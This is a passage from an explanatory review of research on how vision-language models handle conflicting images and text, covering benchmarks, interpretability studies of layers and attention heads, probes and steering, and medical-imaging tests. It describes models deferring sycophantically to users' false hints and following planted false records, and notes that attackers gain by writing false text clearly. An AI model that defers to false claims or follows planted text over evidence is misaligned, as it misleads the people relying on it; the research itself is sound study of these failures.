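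Each question appears under up to four conditions: both the image and the text support the right answer, only the image does, only the text does, or neither does. An altered record corresponds to the condition where only the image is right, and a swapped picture to the one where only the text is right. Including both lets researchers tell sound judgement from a fixed habit, because a model that always follows the text will do well when only the text is right and badly when only the image is.

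The four open models that Catapang tested mostly behaved in this habitual way. Their accuracy was 17 to 46 percentage points lower when the sources disagreed than when they agreed, and the models that leaned toward text did particularly badly when only the image was right.

The models also failed in different ways. Qwen3-VL-4B declined to answer in 31.7% of conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave an answer that neither source supported in 51.9%. Many tests would count both as failures, but the difference matters at a reception desk. A receptionist will probably ask the visitor if the model gives no answer, but may use an invented name if it gives one.

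Models often follow false text even when they can tell from the image that it is false. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) put each false claim to eight models designed for quick decisions, as a separate yes-or-no question about the image. The models rejected 86% of the claims, but they got 26% of the decisions wrong when the same claims appeared in a description accompanying a task. Because they accepted only about 14% of the claims when asked directly, misreading the image probably explains no more than about half of those errors. A direct question also draws attention to the claim, which an ordinary task does not.

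Conflicting descriptions overturned 43% of initially correct decisions about faults in industrial products, 23% of those about whether a robot had completed its task, and 8% of those about what type of document a picture showed. The difference may arise because a small scratch on a metal part is harder to see than the layout of an invoice.

### The same evidence as text or as a picture

A photo and a caption differ in content as well as form, so a preference for one could come from either. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* removes the difference in content. The researchers took passages that contradicted a model's stored knowledge and presented each one either as typed text or as a picture of the same words. They counted a model as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer three times out of three, and summarised the results as a gap:

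G = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate)

A positive gap means that the model followed the passage more often when it came as a picture than when it came as text. On ConflictQA, one of the two datasets, GPT-5.4 had a gap of +15 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of +43, which means that Claude followed the picture two and a half times as often as the text. The gap does not show the rates themselves, since 50% and 20% give the same gap as 5% and 2%. The older LLaVA models had negative gaps, which agrees with Deng and colleagues' results for that family.

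In a second test, the researchers gave the model one passage as text and another as an image. The passages supported different answers, and both contradicted the model's stored knowledge. In the ConflictQA results, the order of the passages made a large difference to the model's answers.

| Model | Picture first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 |
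| InternVL3-38B | −21 | +85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69 | +74 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 |

InternVL3-38B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed whichever passage came last. When the researchers reversed the order, eight of the 13 models switched which passage they followed on the ConflictQA dataset, and six did on NQ-Swap. The gaps were generally smaller on NQ-Swap, where the two passages differ only in the answer, than on ConflictQA, where they are entirely different.

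These results suggest that a model's answer can depend on whether the software puts the record before or after the photo, which a developer may decide without much thought. The effect of the order differs between models. Deng and colleagues found that putting the text first made Phi-3.5 more likely to follow it, the opposite of the pattern for InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

Telling the model to consider both sources jointly did not reliably make it even-handed either. When the picture came first, GPT-5.4 was almost balanced without this instruction, at +2, but the gap grew to +71 with it.

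All the images in this study are pictures of written passages. Models that favour a pictured passage over a typed one may not favour a photo of a face over a typed name. The study does show that a general preference for text can't fully explain the results, since the content was the same in both forms.

### Why models differ

*When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile many of these results. It argues that whether a model follows the image or the text depends on how certain the model is about each source on a given question, and on its general bias toward one or the other.

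They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads it over several:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the probability that the model gives to each. Suppose that from the photo alone, a model is split evenly between a red and an orange lanyard. The entropy is 0.693. From the record alone, it gives blue 90% and one other colour 10%, and the entropy is 0.325. The relative uncertainty of the text is the difference divided by the average:

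ΔH = 2 × (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image) = 2 × (0.325 − 0.693) / (0.325 + 0.693) = −0.72

A negative value means that the model is more certain about the text.

To vary the two uncertainties separately, the researchers paired simple pictures of coloured shapes with texts that gave a different colour. They made the pictures harder by shrinking or partly hiding the shape, and the texts harder by requiring some reasoning. An easy text would say that the square is blue, and a hard one that it has the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings. All six models they tested followed the text steadily less often as it became more uncertain relative to the image.

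Zhang, Wang and colleagues define a model's balance point as the value of ΔH at which it follows each source half the time. Qwen models had negative balance points, while those of LLaVA models were near or above zero. In the lanyard example, a model with a balance point of 0 would follow the record more often, and one with −1 would more often follow the photo because it follows text only when the text is much clearer.

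An overall text-following rate can mislead, partly because it also depends on how well the model reads each input. On this dataset, Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL did because it was better at reading these pictures. Qwen2.5-VL actually had the stronger preference for images, since its balance point was lower and it kept to the image even when the text was considerably clearer. Two studies can therefore report opposite preferences for the same model if one uses clear photos and long passages and the other uses cluttered photos and short captions.

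In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) blurred images in three steps and gave them to Qwen3-VL-8B, both alone and with contradictory text.

| Photo | Correct from photo alone | With false text: follows photo | With false text: follows text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Slight blur | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| Moderate blur | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
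| Heavy blur | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

With heavy blur, the model could still answer about two thirds of the questions from the photo alone, but it almost never used the photo once the text contradicted it. A sharp switch to the text can be rational, since a model that must give one answer should give the likelier one even if the margin is small. But the blur did not make the text any more likely to be true. Poor lighting at the reception desk would likewise make the model more likely to accept a false record, without any further effort from the attacker.

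*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) degrades the text as well as the image, and finds that preference between them follows an S-shaped curve whose position depends on the model and the dataset. The bias is a shift of the whole curve toward one source. A judge that weighed the evidence correctly would also produce an S-shaped curve, because in the lanyard calculation the probability changes slowly when one source is much better and quickly when the two are close in quality.

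The model weighs each source by entropy, which measures how sharply the source points to one answer, whereas a sound judge would consider how often the source is right. A false sentence can point to one answer as sharply as a true one. "Wears a red lanyard" is unambiguous whoever wrote it, so an attacker can gain an advantage simply by writing clearly.

How images are prepared before they reach the model also affects whether it follows the image or the text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* reports that Qwen2.5-VL normally has a slight preference for passages shown as images on NQ-Swap (a gap of +10). Cutting its images into small views, as LLaVA's software does, moved the gap to −37, close to LLaVA's own −35. Small views may have made the words harder to read, which would fit the uncertainty explanation. Resizing LLaVA's images by Qwen's method barely changed LLaVA's preference, so image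 preparation can't be the only cause.

### Agreeing with a user and trusting a record

Models also tend to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It can look the same as trust in a record, because in both cases the model follows text in the prompt over what the image shows. But the causes may differ, since training that rewards answers people like can teach a model to give in to users, whereas retrieval systems are meant to answer from their records.

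*PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models agree with users on 2,003 questions about 751 images. It asked each question without a hint, with a correct hint, and with a false hint such as "I see a wolf there" for a picture of a dog. The false hint turned a right answer into a wrong one on 5% of all questions for GPT-5, 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17% for Qwen-VL-Max and 23% for Janus-Pro-7B. Of the questions each model had first answered correctly, the false hint changed about 7%, 11%, 26% and 48%, respectively.

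Some of those changes are probably random. On 3% of questions, GPT-5 went from right to wrong after a correct hint but stayed right after the false one, which agreement with the user can't explain. The rate after false hints was only slightly higher, at 5%, so agreement with users seems to have changed very few of GPT-5's answers on this test.

Difficulty also affected how much the model relied on the text. On picture puzzles, which Qwen-VL-Max couldn't solve reliably, it almost always repeated the hint. It scored 43% without a hint, 100% with a correct hint and 3% with a false one.

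The persuasion test by Zhang, Ding and colleagues measures trust in text and deference to the user together, because the false text arrives as a message from the user. GPT-4o kept only 26% of its right answers when the user simply insisted on a wrong one, but 80% to 87% when the user offered reasons, credentials or emotion. If the model had been relying on evidence, simple insistence should have been the least effective. In Deng and colleagues' test, where false text came as background information with a warning, GPT-4o kept about 90% of its accuracy on photo questions. The comparison is rough because the questions and wording differ, but GPT-4o's low score under insistence probably reflects deference to the user more than trust in text.

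GPT-5's good result on PENDULUM is therefore limited evidence of how it would handle false records. A receptionist who asks "Who is this?" offers no opinion for the model to agree with, and the false name comes from a source the model is instructed to use. Training a model to resist users' false claims might not make it more likely to question a database. A controlled comparison would use the same photo and question in two runs, with the same false sentence in the user's message in one and in the record in the other.

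### Older and newer models

Much of this evidence comes from open models that are small or several generations old. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the balance points on LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6 and on early Qwen models, and the highest text-following rates in *Words or Vision* also come from such models. CMC-Bench and the blur test use newer but small open models. The difficulty effect in *Mixed Signals* also appears in GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024.

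Stronger commercial models have generally resisted false text better. Examples are Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o in 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the persuasion test, and GPT-5, which had the best results on PENDULUM. However, size and price do not fully explain the differences, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse under persuasion than most of the small open models.

The evidence on 2026 models is mixed. GPT-5.4 does not favor text as LLaVA does, but whether it followed the image or the text depended heavily on the order of the sources and on a short instruction.

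Newer benchmarks test frontier models on inputs where the text and image conflict. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) covers 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) includes GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and reports that how much models rely on each source depends on the task. One of its tests pairs a picture of one maths problem with the typed text of another. The test also gives models each problem on its own, both as a picture and as text, which helps to distinguish a model that prefers the typed problem from one that can't read the picture.

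## What happens inside the model when the sources disagree

When a visitor's lanyard is red but the model answers "blue", as the record says, the answer alone is not enough to tell why. The model may have misread the photo, or it may have registered red and then followed the record anyway. A better image encoder would help only in the first case. Researchers can tell the two cases apart in open models because they can read and change the models' internal activations.

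### Layers, heads and two tools

A vision-language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or small patches of the image. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, typically 28 to 80. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens. One head might carry "red" from the patch with the lanyard to the last token, where the model produces its answer. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately, and much of the model's knowledge seems to be stored in these networks.

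The logit lens reads the model's provisional answer partway through the stack. Normally only the last layer's list goes through the output matrix W, which gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The logit lens applies W to the list h from an earlier layer l instead:

scores at layer l = W × h(l)

Researchers turn the scores into probabilities and compare the two rival answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, measure the image's lead at each layer:

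lead(l) = log [P(image's answer) / P(text's answer)]

Suppose that at layer 20 the model gives red 60% and blue 20%. Red's lead over blue is log 3, or about 1.10. If the last layer gives red 10% and blue 70%, the lead falls to about −1.95 and the model answers "blue". The reading at layer 20 is approximate, because training fits W to the last layer's lists, not to those from earlier layers.

Patching tests which components of the model affect its answer. Researchers run the model twice, for instance with a red lanyard and with a blue one, and copy one component's output from the first run into the second. If the answer changes, that component carried information that affected it. In a related test, called ablation, they set a component's output to zero and see what the model can no longer do.

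### When the model settles on an answer

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* used both tools on CLEVR-CONFLICT, a set of images paired with false statements about them. LLaVA-v1.6's answers agreed with the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL's in 80.7%. The logit lens showed that LLaVA's leading answer settled around the middle of its layers, while Qwen's flipped sharply near the end.

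The researchers then replaced MLP outputs in the layers where each model's answer becomes fixed. This flipped 73.3% of the answers in which Qwen had followed the text but only 23.4% of those in which LLaVA had, which suggests that LLaVA's decision is spread over more components. Qwen followed the text in at most 19.3% of cases, so its flips amount to no more than about 14% of all its answers, compared with up to 21% for LLaVA. The MLPs pushed toward the text's answer only when a contradictory text was present, so they seem to amplify a preference that starts elsewhere.

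Li and colleagues tracked whether the model favoured the image's answer or the text's at each layer, using 5,969 questions about everyday photos that covered things such as colour, number and position. When LLaVA-1.6-7B wrongly followed a false text, the image's answer was on average ahead through the early and middle layers and fell behind in the late ones. At the sharpest change between layers, 85% of the failures moved toward the text, while 89% of the cases that ended correctly moved toward the image. Part of this contrast follows from the definition of a failure as a case where the text's answer leads at the end. The image's earlier lead is more informative, because it suggests that the model had extracted the relevant information from the photo.

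The two studies place the decision at different depths in nominally the same LLaVA model, which may be due to the pictures they used. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image's answer overtook its rival between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model and on whether the question was about colour or size. A monitor that watches one fixed layer would therefore need to be set up separately for each model, and perhaps for each kind of question.

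### Heads that route the request

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four 7-billion-parameter models images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They asked either what was in the image or what the caption said, so every question had a clear right answer. Qwen2.5-VL named the object in the image 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC, a collection of ordinary photos, but only 34.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels.

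To see why, researchers clustered the model's internal representations of the inputs. On Pascal VOC, the inputs clustered by image when the question was about the image and by caption when it was about the caption. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images, they clustered by caption for both questions. Across all models, datasets and questions, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with how much better the clusters matched the requested source than the other one.

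The researchers then multiplied the output of individual heads in Qwen2.5-VL by factors from −10 to 10. Some heads, which they call router heads, favoured whichever source the question asked about. Others promoted either the image's answer or the caption's, regardless of the question. The table shows accuracy after they amplified one head of each kind tenfold. They had picked the heads using Pascal VOC. CUB-Color pairs bird photos with captions that give the wrong colour.

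| Amplified head | Asked for image: VOC | CIFAR-10 | CUB-Color | Asked for caption: VOC | CIFAR-10 | CUB-Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 34.5% | 59.4% | 86.0% | 98.3% | 78.1% |
| Router | 95.2% | 44.5% | 60.8% | 92.3% | 98.1% | 73.2% |
| Image | 96.3% | 47.5% | 63.1% | 55.0% | 90.5% | 43.5% |
| Caption | 73.5% | 24.8% | 40.3% | 96.3% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

The router head helped with both questions on Pascal VOC, but on CUB-Color it lowered accuracy on captions by 4.9 points. Hua and colleagues suggest that Qwen's trouble identifying the birds' colours may be the cause. This failure matters because a slightly wrong colour is a more realistic false record than a car captioned as a horse. The router head helped most on CIFAR-10, but the model still got more than half of the image questions there wrong.

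Router heads also depend on the question naming the source to use. A receptionist who asks "What colour is the lanyard?" wants the true colour but doesn't say which source to use. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) comes closer to that case. It patched single heads from a run without a conflict into a run with one, and found some heads that drive the false answer and others that resist it.

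### The image against stored knowledge

A picture can also contradict what the model learned in training. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called WHOOPS-AHA! from pictures of absurd scenes. One shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6) gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "sun" rose to 26% and "moon" fell to 17%. In Gemma3-12B, "moon" fell from nearly 100% to 0.02%, and "sun" rose to 44%.

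Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens on every attention head to find the 20 that most favoured the picture's answer and the 20 that most favoured the usual answer from stored knowledge. The picture group gave 61% of its attention to the image, against 29% for the knowledge group. When the researchers weakened the picture group's attention to the image and strengthened the knowledge group's attention to the text, LLaVA-NeXT's rate of usual answers rose from 27% to 74%. The reverse change cut it to 16%. Making the same changes to 100 random heads had little effect. Weakening the picture group also didn't hurt accuracy on POPE, a standard test of whether a model can tell which objects a photo contains. The heads therefore seem to matter mainly when the picture and stored knowledge conflict.

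In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) recoloured pictures of everyday objects and asked five models two questions about each. For a blue strawberry, for example, they asked what colour this strawberry is and what colour strawberries usually are. The models answered the "usually" question correctly 92% to 96% of the time with ordinary pictures, but only 18% to 56% of the time with recoloured ones, because they often gave the colour in the picture.

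Patching showed that only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads strongly influenced which colour the model gave, and most of these were in the second half of the layers. In cases where a model had answered both questions correctly, the researchers switched off the heads that promoted the right source. This changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the model uses the picture's colour by default and relies on a few heads to bring in stored knowledge. Some of these heads redirect information, and a few in the late layers write the answer itself.

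The effect also appeared with absurd pictures that didn't involve colour, such as a snowplough clearing sand. The same procedure changed 38% to 59% of the stored-knowledge answers and 4% to 14% of the picture answers, though each model was tested on only 17 to 33 examples. A more serious objection is that the two questions differ in wording, so the heads may be reacting to the word "usually" rather than weighing the sources. When the researchers chose heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed, switching those heads off changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture, and the asymmetry remained but was weaker.

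Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which a model is shown a blue banana and answers "yellow". They measured the distance between the model's internal lists for a blue banana and those for a yellow one. In most of the ten models they tested, this distance was about the same before correct answers as before wrong ones (53.0 and 53.2 for LLaVA-OneVision). These models had encoded the colour but did not use it. In the small LLaVA-v1.5, though, the distance was 20% greater before correct answers, so weak perception may explain some of its errors.

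Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that copying the last token's list from a yellow-banana run changed at most 1% of answers, while copying the lists for all tokens changed 60% to 84%. In the strawberry work, Lietzow and colleagues patched only the last token and got large effects. The results probably differ because Lietzow and colleagues kept the picture fixed and changed the question. A change in the picture is spread over many image tokens, and the last token may not yet contain that information at the layers where Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched.

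The results for LLaVA-NeXT suggest a rough ranking of sources. It mostly followed text in the prompt over the image in CLEVR-CONFLICT, and the image over stored knowledge in the tests with wolves and strawberries. A finding that a model "trusts images" is therefore weak evidence of how it handles false records, unless the image was competing with text in the prompt.

### Whether the model registers a conflict it does not mention

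A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, for example to tell matching pairs from contradictory ones. Hua and colleagues' probe was nearly 100% accurate in the last layers on Pascal VOC, including for models that went on to report the wrong source. It also worked in the middle layers on objects that were not in its training data, so it was not just memorising pairs.

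Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, took more care to rule out shortcuts. They paired coloured shapes with captions and tested the probe on colours left out of its training. They also included harmless captions that named a second colour for a different shape, so the probe could not succeed by counting colour words. The probe was highly accurate from layer 10 of LLaVA-OneVision-7B onward.

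The signal was strongest when the model was undecided between the two answers. When the model strongly preferred one, the signal was weaker on average and varied more. This is a problem for a monitor at the reception desk, because a receptionist is least likely to check a confident wrong answer.

Tang and colleagues tracked conflicts through long written reasoning in more than 7,500 answers from three models. Their simple probes distinguished types of conflict with an AUC of 93% to 99%, where guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The signal was clearest in layers 15 to 22 of the two 7-billion-parameter models and around layer 39 of the third.

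Those scores use the probe's highest reading within each passage that an automatic annotator had already marked. Monitoring token by token is harder, and there the probe missed 46.6% of conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 tokens involved a conflict, the probe would catch about 27 and raise about 107 false alarms, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Adding up the readings over a whole answer was much more reliable. However, the annotator worked from what the models had written, so some of the conflicts may already have been visible in the text.

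A signal that can be read from a model's activations may not affect its answer. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) gave three models the same questions with the evidence as either sound or an image, and looked for directions in the activations that predicted when the two answers would differ. Two directions predicted this moderately well, but shifting the activations along them changed almost no answers, no more than shifting them in random directions did. Shifting them along three other directions, which encode the model's current answer, changed 83% to 100% of answers at the largest strength.

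Cho and Park's result shows why a probe's accuracy can't establish whether a model uses the signal the probe detects. But they never put two contradictory sources in one prompt, so their result doesn't show that the signals found by Hua, Nguyen and Tang go unused. An outside program can detect the contradiction from information inside these models. It is still unknown whether the models use that information, and whether a stronger signal would make them mention the conflict.

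### Steering the answer

Researchers can reliably push a model toward one source. The CLEVR-CONFLICT study did this by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state while it ran, and the same method could push the model toward either the image or the text. The added numbers don't depend on which source is true, so the method can also push the model toward the wrong one.

Suppose the image's lead is −0.5 for two visitors, so the model follows the record for both. The first wears a red lanyard that the record wrongly lists as blue. The second wears a blue lanyard that the record lists correctly, but it looks red under the lobby lights. Steering that adds 1 to the lead raises both leads to 0.5. The model now answers "red" for both visitors, which fixes its answer for the first but makes its answer for the second wrong.

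In these experiments, making a model favor one source made it worse at reporting the other. When Hua and colleagues amplified their image head, the model gained 4.6 points on image questions in Pascal VOC and lost 31.0 on caption questions. When Ortu and colleagues raised the rate of usual answers to 74%, LLaVA-NeXT became more likely to write "moon" under a picture of the sun, which is an improvement only if the picture is the unreliable source.

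Tang and colleagues found that steering a model toward the source that their benchmark treats as reliable worked much better than steering it the other way. They suspect that models have a built-in estimate of which source is reliable. If so, steering would be least effective where that estimate is wrong. A method that compares the model's output for the original picture with its output for a distorted copy cut the rate of image–text conflict in one model's reasoning from 10% to 5%, but raised it from 3% to 15% in another's.

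Li and colleagues intervene only when a confident answer from the middle layers disappears by the final layer. This leaves most other answers unchanged, but it still assumes that the earlier answer was better. If the photo is out of date and the record is current, the late change may correct the answer.

### From coloured shapes to names and records

Most of this evidence comes from shapes, animals and fruit. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) tested the situation closest to the reception desk example. They gave models a false text about a celebrity, then the celebrity's photo or name, and asked a question such as what the person is most famous for. They kept only cases in which the model recognised the person and knew the true answer. The table shows how often models gave the occupation they had learned in training rather than the false one in the text.

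| Model | Given the name | Given the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.4% | 21.6% |

The models were generally more resistant to the false text when given a photo instead of a name, apparently because of timing. When the prompt gives a name, attention links it to the false text in the early layers, and this suppresses the MLPs that would otherwise supply the remembered fact. Blocking that attention restored the remembered answers. A face takes more layers to recognise, and by then those MLPs have already run. Copying the photo's activations from a late layer into the first, so that the model began with the face already recognised, reduced remembered answers to near the rate for names.

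This resistance is partly a side effect of slow recognition, and it doesn't cover every fact. For birth years, no model gave the remembered year in more than 7% of cases, whether it was shown a name or a photo. When asked to reason step by step, the models still showed gaps of 16 to 31 points between photos and names.

In another test, which resembles a record with a stored picture, the researchers replaced the name in the false text with a photo and the words "the person pictured". When the question used the identical photo, the models accepted the false text more often than when the text named the person. The effect was weaker when the question used a different photo of the same person. This weaker result is the relevant one for a reception camera, because it takes a new photo each time.

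None of this protects Ruth Adeyemi, because the models have learned nothing about her. Paraselli and colleagues' results also don't cover a famous face under the wrong name, because they falsified facts about people but left the names unchanged.

Model size is less of a concern than it was, since Nooralahzadeh et al. and Paraselli et al. both included models with 72 billion parameters. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) applied patching to the more recent Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. The leading commercial models are harder to study because outside researchers can't inspect their layers.

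## Medical images paired with wrong or altered evidence

Researchers can still test commercial models from outside by changing the inputs and comparing the answers. Some of the most recent tests use medical images. A patient's file combines images with written reports, and hospitals sometimes file an image under the wrong patient. Researchers have also tested whether radiologists notice such mistakes, which gives a human baseline.

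### Trick-or-Treat

In *Trick-or-Treat* (November 2026), Banerjee, Lee and colleagues tested whether a chest X-ray changes what a model reports seeing in an ordinary photo. They chose 40 conditions that can show both in the chest and on the outside of the body. Chickenpox, for example, can cause pneumonia as well as crusted blisters. For each condition, they paired one real X-ray with each of two photos. The matched photo shows a sign of the condition, such as the blisters. The mismatched photo shows something similar that has little or no connection with the condition, such as ordinary pimples.

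The X-rays came from a public collection, and clinicians confirmed that each matched its condition. The 80 photos are synthetic, because medical datasets rarely include an X-ray and a clinical photo of the same patient. The researchers made them with one of Google's image generators, either basing one photo in a pair on the other or deriving both from a shared original. The person, pose and background therefore stay the same while the finding changes. One to three physicians approved the final version of each case.

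Each model described every photo twice, once on its own and once alongside the X-ray. In the prompt for the pairs, the researchers said that both images came from the same patient. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then compared each description of the photo with a caption stating what the photo showed. A description counted as a false positive if it included a significant sign of disease that wasn't in the photo, and as a false negative if it left out a sign that was. The table shows how the rates of both errors changed when the researchers added the X-ray.

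| Model | False positives, mismatched photos | False positives, matched photos | False negatives, matched photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% → 57.5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 10% → 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% → 45% | 10% → 7.5% | 7.5% → 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% → 45% | 25% → 17.5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |

The X-ray helped when it pointed to the same disease as the photo and did harm when it didn't. Both effects would follow if the X-ray biased the models' reading of the photo toward whatever it suggested. An abnormal X-ray might instead make a model more likely to report disease of any kind. That should also have raised false positives on the matched photos, but they fell there, though the drop was not statistically significant. Pairing the harmless photos with normal X-rays would better separate the two explanations.

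### Why Gemini's rise is not significant

Because each model described the same photos under both conditions, the researchers could use McNemar's exact test, which counts only the photos whose result changed. Let b be the number of photos that drew a false positive only with the X-ray, and c the number that drew one only without it. If the X-ray made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. When c is the smaller number and n = b + c, the chance of a split at least this uneven is:

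p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, c)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

GPT-6 Astra's false positives on 40 mismatched photos rose from 15 to 23. If nine photos became false positives and one stopped being one, then p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 1,024, or 0.02, which matches the published value. Claude Fable 5.1's false positives rose from 10 to 18, with the same p-value. Gemini 4 Argon's rose from 14 to 18, and a split of 5 to 1 gives p = 2 × (1 + 6) / 64, or 0.22, which also matches the published value. No other split fits the published figures for any of the three models.

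A net rise of four photos could not have been significant, because even with no changes in the other direction, p would have been 2/16, or 0.125. Forty photos are too few to distinguish a rise of this size from chance, so the result does not show that Gemini resists the effect. With all three models pooled, p is below 0.001. Pooling treats the models' results on the same photo as independent, which overstates the certainty if some photos tend to mislead every model.

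### Features that were not in the photo

Given only the photo of pimples, Claude Fable 5.1 reported no blisters and described the spots as all at a similar stage. When it also received the X-ray, it reported blisters at different stages, as in chickenpox. GPT-6 Astra identified pale-yellow nail polish in another photo. After the researchers added an X-ray showing fluid around both lungs, it described thickened, discoloured nails, which would fit yellow nail syndrome, a rare condition.

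Banerjee and colleagues selected these examples, and the rates in the table count every false positive, whether or not it fit the X-ray. It is therefore unclear how often the invented sign matched the suggested disease. The descriptions also can't show whether the X-ray changed how the model processed the photo or only what it wrote. In either case, a doctor who reads about blisters and pneumonia may treat them as independent evidence when the model derived one from the other.

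Both sources in this test are images, and they do not contradict each other, because a patient can have both pneumonia and pimples, so the models had no inconsistency to report. However, the second image can change a model's description of the first, and a written record may have the same effect. If Adeyemi's record said that she wore glasses, a model that received the record and photo together might describe glasses that were not in the photo, and then find no conflict. Trick-or-Treat can't show whether text has this effect.

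### Written reports against the X-ray

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared misleading text with misleading images on the same 240 chest X-rays. For each, a radiologist confirmed the true finding and chose a plausible false one. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, picked a finding from a list of 12, first from the X-ray alone and then with extra material meant to suggest the false finding. The table gives averages across the models, counting for each model only the X-rays it identified correctly without the extra material.

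| Extra material | Changed to a wrong answer | Of those, chose the false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the scan | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Another patient's earlier X-ray | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow pointing to the wrong place | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Text and images both disrupted the models' answers, but text was much more likely to lead the models to a particular false finding. When the models changed their answers, they chose that finding 74.6% of the time after text and 17.6% of the time after images. The gap may partly reflect the misleading images used, because the researchers did not check whether the false finding was recognisable from those images alone.

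The models also changed 29.2% of their correct answers when they received a genuine earlier X-ray of the same patient. Another patient's X-ray raised this by only 6.5 points. Some of the instability probably comes from lucky guesses, since the models identified only 8% to 36% of the findings from the X-ray alone and random guessing would score about 8%.

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested models on an easier question, whether a chest X-ray is normal or abnormal. They replaced the text accompanying each of 1,000 X-rays with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. When they instead replaced the X-ray and kept the text, accuracy fell only to 82% for both models.

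The second result adds less than it seems to. Both tests pair an X-ray of one kind with text of the other, but the correct answer is the one that matches the X-ray in the first test and the one that matches the text in the second. In both, the models gave the answer that matched the text 82% or 83% of the time.

Following the text was reasonable given the information the models had. GPT-5 and Gemini both scored 83% from the text alone, compared with 67% and 68%, respectively, from the X-ray alone. By the same calculation as for the lanyard, when GPT-5's text-based and X-ray-based answers disagree, the odds that the text-based answer is right are (0.83 × 0.33) to (0.67 × 0.17), a probability of about 71%. However, that calculation assumes the text belongs to the patient in the X-ray, and here it belonged to someone else.

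Restrepo and colleagues found that telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference. In a pilot by Lee and colleagues, however, a prompt that drew attention to possible conflicts made GPT-5.5 change fewer answers after misleading text.

Restrepo and colleagues also added up to five invented older reports to the prompt, four about other parts of the body and one about an earlier chest X-ray with the opposite result. The stronger models lost little accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 86% to 84% and Gemini from 86% to 85%. But the prompt also included the patient's true current report, so the models may have followed the newer text over the older text without relying on the X-ray.

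### False text inside the scan

False text can also appear inside the image. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, asked ten models whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. (OCR, or optical character recognition, means reading text from an image.) On clean scans, the median model detected 79% of the tumours and correctly identified 59% of the tumour-free scans. When the researchers placed a visible radiology report in the image, no model identified any scan as tumour-free correctly.

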